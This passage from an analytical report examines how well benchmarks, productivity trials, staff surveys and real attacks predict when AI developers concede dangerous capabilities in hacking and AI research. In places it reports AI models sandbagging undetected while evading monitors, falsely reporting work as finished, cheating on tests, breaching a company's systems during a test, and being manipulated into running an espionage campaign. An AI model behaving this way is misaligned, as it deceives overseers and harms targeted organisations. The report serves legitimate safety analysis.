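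Forecasters can also use RE-Bench without extrapolating scores, by tracking the time budget at which people overtake the models and estimating when it will reach the length of a real project. In 2024 it was a little under eight hours. This method is similar to using METR's time horizons, and METR included the RE-Bench problems among the tasks behind its original trend, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

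### What the tests leave out

In nearly all of these tests, the model does not choose the problem. PaperBench also gives it an idea that a published paper has already shown to work. Researchers put much of their effort into deciding which of many plausible ideas deserves an experiment, and a poor choice can waste weeks. Six auditing tasks in the debugging test are the closest OpenAI's suite comes to testing this judgement. The model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that researchers had found in real experiments. It isn't told what to look for, but each task contains a problem that is known to exist.

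Feedback is also much quicker and clearer than in real research. An agent working on NanoGPT can time its own training program, and an agent on MLE-Bench Revised can submit up to three solutions and see how each scores on the hidden test data before trying to improve. A research group testing a new training method may wait weeks for a result and then disagree about what caused it. Agents whose main strength is trying many solutions quickly, as on RE-Bench, lose much of that advantage when each attempt is slow and it is unclear which was best.

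The tests are also small. OpenAI notes that doing well on NanoGPT does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate a frontier-scale training run, or to reduce its risks beforehand. Such a run uses thousands of chips for months, so a developer can't make ten attempts and keep the best one, and some faults appear only at that scale. The RE-Bench problem about predicting settings from small experiments covers part of the planning, but a model loses only a few points for an error there.

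Newer benchmarks address some of these omissions. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems. The model therefore faces questions that no one has already answered, but the lack of known answers makes scoring harder.

How much the omissions matter depends on how large a share of research they make up. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

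1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

A model could get full marks on every test in the suite and still fall well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Suppose that the tests represent 70 percent of research work, and that models become able to do that part ten times as fast. Research then goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the tested part took no time, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. That would be enough for Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, but a fivefold acceleration requires AI to speed up at least 80 percent of the work.

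The strongest reply is that the remaining work would change. If experiments took a tenth of the effort to set up, a laboratory could try more ideas and depend less on choosing well, or replace some large training runs with many small ones. Both would shrink the part of research that AI cannot speed up. But experiments also need computing power, and writing code faster does not supply more of it. This limits how far extra attempts can make up for poor choices, and the tests do not measure where that limit is.

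### Whether a failed test shows inability

Developers can still use tests with all these gaps if a system must be able to pass them to automate research, even though passing doesn't prove that it can. Any system that could replace OpenAI's researchers should be able to fix the bugs they fix. Failing the tests would then support an inability claim, and the developer would lose only that support if the system passed.

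Suppose, for example, that a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model can automate research. A model with that ability would pass the test 95 percent of the time, and one without it would pass 50 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2 percent. If it passes, the chance rises to 32 percent. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A pass proves little, but it leaves a risk too large for the developer to rule out. As weaker models improve, a pass becomes even weaker evidence. Once models without the ability pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate only from 20 to 21 percent.

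A failure is reassuring only if capable models almost never fail. If faulty tasks or poor elicitation made them fail 20 percent of the time instead of 5, a failure would lower the estimate only to 9 percent. OpenAI's retired question set included problems that no model could solve under test conditions, so failing those was no evidence of inability. PostTrainBench Lite has to give agents that cheat a 0, because cheating would otherwise raise scores, but a capable model that cheats then gets the same result as one that cannot do the work.

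A model that loses to an expert given the same amount of time could still speed up research a great deal, because a company can run thousands of copies at once, day and night, and use only their best results. This would have had limited benefit in the 2024 version of RE-Bench, where agents gained little from more attempts. If a model gains more from extra attempts, comparing one agent with one person could seriously understate what the company can do.

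The argument fits OpenAI's Critical threshold better than its High threshold. High requires only that a model have the effect of a very capable engineering assistant, and such an assistant would probably also fail to fix some of the 41 bugs. The test contains only bugs that OpenAI's researchers eventually solved, so people score 100 percent by design. A fairer comparison would give the same bugs to engineers who had never seen them. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether Astra's 78 percent in September was below the level of a good assistant or already above it.

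Passing a debugging test is also more informative about High than about Critical. Fixing a colleague's experiment is part of an assistant's job, so a model that does it reliably has shown some of the capability High describes. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model could choose a research direction or run a large training project, which are the abilities in question at Critical.

Once models pass these tests, a developer that still believes its inability claim needs other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests for AI research, so it turned partly to a survey of its own staff.

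## What use inside companies and attacks in the world show

Surveys like Anthropic's from February 2026 are cheap to run and cover work that no test imitates. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers took longer when they used AI but believed afterward that it had made them faster.

### Two trials with programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent, but they actually took 19 percent longer with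 AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, and the tools are long out of date. For inability claims, the gap between belief and measurement matters more than the size of the slowdown, because staff surveys collect the same kind of estimate.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In results published in February (METR 2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

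METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the developers who value AI most did not take part. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate probably explains some of the refusals. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take the developer 20.

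In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 4 percent on eight of them and by 90 percent on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial finds a saving of 4 percent instead of the 21 percent saved across all ten.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The 2025 trial had some of the same trouble. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The problem gets worse as AI improves, so this trial design would be least reliable when AI speeds work up a lot. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

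### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

When Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic mainly asked them whether three months of improvements to tools and supporting software were more than 50 percent likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

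Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported a final count of zero out of 16.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never gave a direct answer. METR had larger objections to the questionnaire itself. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 percent, so Anthropic would have reported the same result even if all 15 of the others had put the chance at 40 percent. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and one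 heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had read only summaries of them.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

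In April, Anthropic asked 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50 percent chance of one within three months. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had in the previous survey, but it didn't hold any this time. The initial answers had barely changed in two months, from five of 16 staff considering replacement possible to five of 18, although Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger model. A yes-or-no question put to so few people is too coarse to show a trend, so it can't be used to forecast when inability claims will lapse.

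By then the question also no longer matched the policy. Anthropic's threshold had become a model that could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, or that roughly doubled the pace of progress. A model could roughly double the pace while falling well short of replacing a junior colleague. METR's review gives the example of AI doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people only choose the direction.

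Staff answers can be biased in either direction. People may overrate a tool they enjoy using, as the developers in the 2025 trial seem to have done. In Anthropic's first weeks of using Mythos Preview, several staff similarly credited it with a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or different in kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Staff may also underrate a model, because they know that a "yes" could bring their employer extra obligations, or because they have used it for only a few weeks and don't know how much more it could do with better tools. Results also depend on who is surveyed. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users and produced higher productivity estimates than the February one, which deliberately included other staff.

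Anthropic has since put more weight on records of actual use. In June, it examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, the model declared a software release healthy after looking for only one type of error. When the problem was discovered, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Anthropic used Claude to find these cases, so the true rates may be higher.

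In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". Its most important reason was daily use of the model. It also cited CoBench, an internal test that places a model in a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Unlike the survey, CoBench gives a score that can track progress from one model to the next. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

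### Models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, an outside organisation, ran the same kind of check on itself. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65 percent.

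Epoch tested six models in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt any plan to have models check one another.

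Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This 17-point gap suggests that even a well-fitted benchmark trend can be far off in predicting when models become useful for a particular job.

Epoch's results support the claim that these models cannot replace its staff. They provide much less evidence about whether the models speed up the staff's work, because a draft that meets four fifths of the requirements may save days of work or take almost as long to fix as writing one from scratch. Epoch studies AI but does not train frontier models, so its tasks include little of the large-scale engineering that a developer would want to automate.

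### Why more code does not mean equally more research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Neither this increase nor the share of code that AI writes measures research speed. AI could write 95 percent of the code at a company whose researchers now spend their days writing instructions and reviewing the results.

As with the research tests, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. If AI makes 60 percent of research work ten times as fast, a project that took 100 hours now takes 46 (40 for the unchanged part and 6 for the rest), so research goes 2.2 times as fast. If researchers also had to spend ten hours per project checking for the errors that Anthropic found in everyday use, the project would take 56 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.8 times.

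This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of code and other work. If that were so, code could not grow faster than research itself, and an eightfold rise would be impossible. The mix must have changed, or the code must have. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, therefore used a model from economics in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work:

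Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the other work is unchanged, multiplying the amount of code by eight multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for other work, unless the two are very strong complements.

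The estimated gain in research depends much more on what the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If the factor is 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa estimates that coding agents gave Anthropic a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

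AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so more output per researcher doesn't speed it up proportionally. Kwa uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. Under this estimate, multiplying output by 2.8 makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires multiplying output by about 3.5.

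Anthropic sees a much weaker link between productivity and progress than Greenblatt does. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company judged that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress. It thought a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress follows a power law, that implies an exponent of about 0.19, so fourfold productivity speeds up progress by only 1.3 times. With Greenblatt's exponent, the speedup would be 2.1 times, just over Anthropic's threshold. Whether the survey supports an inability claim therefore depends on the exponent, which both sides have estimated only roughly.

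Anthropic also tries to measure the pace directly with an index that combines its models' scores on many benchmarks. Around Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the series. After interviewing the researchers involved, the company attributed the gains to ideas they had developed without significant help from AI, but it considered the details too sensitive to publish. Mythos 5 showed no further acceleration. By September, Anthropic reported early signs of potential acceleration, but no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast, probably in large part because of AI, is harder to reconcile with a weak link between AI use and faster progress.

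### Attacks in the world

Some of the evidence on hacking comes from real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and disrupted. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into automating 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion work, from scouting targets to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they breached a small number of these.

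By the same bottleneck calculation, if people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, and if that share reflects their hours, the same team could run five to ten times as many intrusions. That is close to OpenAI's High threshold, which describes a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The campaign is poor evidence about other inability claims. The state-sponsored group presumably had skilled operators, so its success doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. A few breaches among 30 targets also don't show that the model could defeat hardened systems by itself.

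A successful attack shows that a model's skills carry over to real networks with real defenders, which tests leave open. But this evidence comes late, because someone has to obtain the model and learn to use it for attacks, and then a victim or the developer has to notice, work out what the AI did and decide to publish. Developers can take even longer to draw the conclusion. Anthropic's report came out three months before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. An attack can also reveal a capability before release, as when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face during a test in 2026 (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

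A lack of known attacks by AI is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose that AI does most of the work in five attacks, that investigators recognise its role in one out of five such attacks, and that they publish half of the cases they recognise. Each attack then has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five does. Much of the public record depends on developers choosing to report misuse, as Anthropic did again in September 2026. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no records to examine.

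Restricting access also makes the number of attacks a poor guide to a model's capability. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, so few reported attacks in the months after its launch would have been evidence more about the restrictions than about the model. METR more reasonably treated a similar lack of reports as evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, because the model was on general sale and a laboratory that had automated its field would often have reasons to announce it, unlike a criminal who had automated breaking into networks. The inference is weaker for AI companies, which keep much of their own research secret.

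## When developers gave up the claims

Checking a forecast requires a dated outcome, and the best ones available are developers' own decisions about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The table lists the main decisions for hacking and AI research. A developer that "cannot rule out" that its model has reached a threshold is making a weaker statement than one that says its model "meets" it.

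| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | "Treated as" High, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Full replacement for an entry-level remote researcher | Ruled out |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold; critical capability level | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
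| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | AI research | Replacement for all research staff, or roughly doubled pace of progress | Not met |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Cybersecurity | High | "Treated as" High |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | AI self-improvement | High | Not reached |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | "Cannot rule out" |
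| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | "Meets" |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Not reached |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | AI research | As in April | Not met |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | "Meets" (GPT-6.2 Sol does not) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Doubled pace of progress | Not met by this model |
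| One day later | Anthropic, models it expected to build | AI research | Doubled pace of progress | Declared met |

An inability claim lapses once the developer says it cannot rule out the capability. By that standard, OpenAI's cybersecurity claims lapsed in February 2026 for the High threshold and on 7 August for the Critical threshold, and its claim for the High threshold in AI self-improvement lapsed on 17 November. Anthropic's claim about AI research also lapsed in November. Anthropic stopped relying on a claim of inability in hacking too, but made no formal finding.

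### High in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave about two months' notice before its first inability claim lapsed. In December 2025, it told Axios that its coming models would probably reach High. It was already privately testing Aardvark, a tool that finds security gaps for developers to fix, and was setting up a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would advise on the line between useful capability and potential misuse. OpenAI expected misuse to become possible with any frontier model in the industry.

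The finding on GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, followed in February. OpenAI soon extended the precaution beyond coding models. AI Productivity describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections designed for High cyber capability. In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the smallest.

OpenAI's wording then became firmer. On 7 August it wrote that it had "assessed" its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. The change makes no practical difference to users, since a model treated as High gets the same safeguards as one shown to reach it, but it does affect how forecasts are scored. February is a good date for scoring a forecast of when OpenAI would stop ruling High out. It is less suitable for a forecast of when a model would demonstrably remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, because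 that may have happened at any time from slightly before February to the summer.

### Astra, from suspicion to finding

OpenAI was already slowing its research before it suspected that Astra had reached Critical. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which covered some of Astra's training, also began as a response to the breach. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

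On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded from the results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day and added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk.

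OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. From 7 August it also monitored every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

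It is debatable whether this satisfied the halt rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. On a strict reading, all training of Astra should have stopped on 7 August. But the rule requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, not to finish building them, and by 18 August the company had defined stronger requirements and begun to implement them. The framework is also unclear about whether the halt applies to a model that only might have reached Critical.

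For more than two weeks, OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest one on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The restart came four days before OpenAI announced its finding on Astra.

That finding came on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. By then OpenAI had run Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws and completed the expert-supervised trials. It now believed that Astra met the threshold, but said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had thus replaced its argument from inability with an argument from safeguards. In one set of tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Because about one attempt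 in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, the case for release also depended on filters, monitoring and restricted access.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The most powerful hacking abilities remained available only to a small group of trusted testers. As far as the public could see, the delay had lasted less than a month.

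OpenAI's evidence for "meets" was thin on parts of the definition, because the expert trials covered only two targets and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. OpenAI also described the finding more loosely than it had defined the threshold. The plain-language summary in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits the requirement of exploits "of all severity levels" and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". Someone who reads the definition literally could still doubt that Astra had reached Critical by September. But an inability claim requires arguing that Astra had not reached it, which would be harder to defend.

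### High in AI self-improvement

OpenAI's inability claim for AI research lapsed between two releases. GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold when OpenAI published its system card on 3 September, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, met it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol remained below the threshold, although both GPT-6.2 models were at Critical in cybersecurity.

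Comments by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already made the September finding look strained. According to Latent Space, he called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. High requires more than an intern, so the two statements are compatible, but telling the two levels apart takes a lot of judgement. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. Part of the essay discusses the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

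A finding that a model is below a threshold is also reliable only if the model tried. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations, or sandbag, without being caught. OpenAI stressed that it had obtained most such results by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Under its framework, OpenAI should respond to sandbagging with either elicitation that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Nothing suggests that Astra held back on the research tests in September. Still, a developer relying on low scores in late 2026 could no longer treat sandbagging as very unlikely, as Goemans and colleagues could in 2024.

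Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, praised the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High "rather than dodging". OpenAI responded to the finding by increasing its monitoring and alignment checks, but Mowshowitz did not expect these to be enough if it mattered most. He also pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, which makes test results less reliable.

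Giving up this claim placed fewer requirements on OpenAI than giving up the one about hacking. For High in AI self-improvement, the framework requires only strong security controls, such as protection against theft of the model. For High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse by outsiders and, when the company uses the model widely in-house, safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Critical in AI self-improvement would trigger the halt rule, and as of November OpenAI had not given up its claim to be below that level.

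### Anthropic's changing claim about AI research

From February to November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly said that its models were below its threshold for AI research, but the threshold changed during that time. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the original threshold partly on the basis of the staff survey that METR criticised.

Anthropic rewrote its policy the same month, changing the threshold and withdrawing its earlier commitment to pause training. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. This is reasonable as a point about competition, but withdrawing the commitment meant that finding a threshold had been crossed no longer had the same automatic consequence.

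Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, describes a shift from ruling thresholds in or out towards an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together. The system card for a significantly more capable model has to explain how that model changes the latest risk report. The new approach gives readers more of the reasoning but gives forecasters fewer yes-or-no findings to use.

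In July, the Claude Opus 5 system card referred to a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". To meet it, progress must speed up a great deal and AI must be the cause, so a doubling that came from buying more chips or hiring more researchers would not count. The cause is hard to establish even with full access to the company's records. Requiring AI to be the cause also lets a developer honestly say it has not reached the threshold while the measured pace is rising, as Anthropic did when it credited the faster progress around Mythos Preview to human ideas.

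Anthropic's public warnings were well ahead of its formal findings. In June it published a post about models improving themselves that called for a global pause in AI development. It also released Claude Fable 5 that month. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the model a step change in usefulness for his own work, but Anthropic's index showed no further acceleration with the underlying model. In August the company raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

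The claim lapsed in November, although no model had refuted it. Anthropic's declaration was about models it expected to build, so it is also a forecast, and scoring another forecast against it means comparing two predictions. If the next models are weaker than Anthropic expects, the actual crossing could come well after November. November is still a sound date for the lapse, because a company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can no longer base its plans on its models' inability.

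### Hacking at Anthropic without a threshold

Anthropic has no formal threshold for hacking, so its views on the subject show mainly in its decisions about who can use a model. It restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released its next model in June in two versions. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release.

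A company that believed its model could do no serious harm would have little reason for such restrictions, so April 2026 is a reasonable date for when Anthropic stopped relying on inability claims for hacking. But no written definition specifies which capability it had stopped ruling out. The restricted release is consistent with Mythos Preview being closer to either OpenAI's High level or its Critical level.

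Later system cards don't settle this, since they report scores but not whether a model crosses a threshold. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave results on five hacking evaluations and noted that it had not trained the model specifically for such tasks. In September it described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the strongest models overall that it had released for cyber work.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

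Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber but not the critical capability level, according to ConductAtlas, which keeps a record of AI companies' documents. As of that model, Google DeepMind therefore still maintained its inability claim for hacking but acknowledged that the margin was shrinking. It is unclear whether Gemini 4, its newer flagship, has reached the critical level.

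This system has an advantage over OpenAI's for forecasters, because the alert gives them an earlier date to check a trend against. But reaching an alert threshold does not mean the claim has lapsed. OpenAI treated its models as High, while Google DeepMind maintained that its model was below the critical level, so counting the alert as a lapse would wrongly suggest that both companies had given up roughly the same claim.

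Google DeepMind has also revised its framework repeatedly. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the first three versions to May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. Version 3.1 later added "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment and proportionate protections when a risk is significant but has not reached a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). One of these levels covers a model's ability to avoid oversight (stealth) and to understand its own circumstances (situational awareness), according to the *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework still has separate critical levels for machine-learning research.

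### How far the dates can be trusted

Developers published most of these findings on the day of a release, so the findings show only that a capability appeared between one model and the next. For High in AI self-improvement, the interval between OpenAI's findings is 75 days, from 3 September to 17 November. For Critical in cybersecurity, it is 29 days, from the GPT-5.6 system card to the announcement about Astra, and is that short only because OpenAI disclosed its suspicion before the release. A forecast that falls inside the interval should count as correct, and missing it by a few weeks on either side means little.

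Precautionary wording affects the date much less for Critical than for High. Choosing 1 September instead of 7 August shifts the Critical date by only 25 days, while the forecasts based on task length were off by many months.

The real dates are earlier by an unknown amount because of internal models. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at High in AI self-improvement that it was deploying externally, so an internal model may have reached High earlier. METR's 2025 forecast allowed 60 days for the lead of internal models over released ones. The same allowance would move the date from 17 November to 18 September, about two weeks after OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below High. That date is plausible, since OpenAI said in September that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, had already shown unprecedented results on its benchmarks.

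The Hugging Face breach raises a similar doubt about when a model first reached Critical. By July, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra had broken into another company's live systems. A model can reach Critical by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI did not count the breach as reaching that level, and designated Astra as its first Critical model. The attack may not have been novel enough, or the targets hardened enough. But OpenAI had underestimated the model responsible, so someone could reasonably date the capability to July.

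When a developer revises its definitions, an earlier forecast may have no matching outcome. OpenAI's definitions are the best basis for scoring because they did not change between April 2025 and the Astra finding in November 2026. In April 2025 the company split "model autonomy" into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, so a 2024 forecast about model autonomy cannot be checked directly against that finding. Anthropic's change in February 2026 causes more trouble because it came nine months before the outcome. Someone who correctly predicted when AI would replace an entry-level researcher could be wrong about when it would double the pace of progress, and vice versa.

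Companies also have wide discretion over when to make a finding. At OpenAI, leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. When Irregular's results and OpenAI's own trials conflicted on hardened targets, OpenAI decided how much weight to give each. OpenAI did not publish the indicative threshold that GPT-6 Astra missed on the research debugging test, so outsiders could not see exactly how narrowly the model fell short.

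No government body could make these findings in the developers' place. When OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra, the Trump administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

Developers have a reason to delay declaring that a model has met a threshold, because the declaration causes fewer delays once the safeguards are ready. OpenAI declared that Astra met Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient, which is consistent with waiting. But OpenAI had already conceded on 7 August that it could not rule Critical out, when the safeguards were not ready and the concession meant delays, so it did not simply wait for a convenient moment. Anthropic's case is harder to interpret because it declared its threshold met nine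 months after withdrawing the commitment to pause, and it is not possible to tell from one declaration whether it would have done the same under the old policy.

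## Expert and model-based forecasts, and how they fared

Google DeepMind commissioned an early set of dated forecasts about dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for skills including hacking and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads and sustains itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities and asked professional forecasters when later models would have them. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. OpenAI's 2026 cyber findings fall within that range, but so would most plausible outcomes. The forecasts also concerned the paper's own tests, which a model could pass long before a developer declared that it had met a threshold.

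### What a survey expected of 2025

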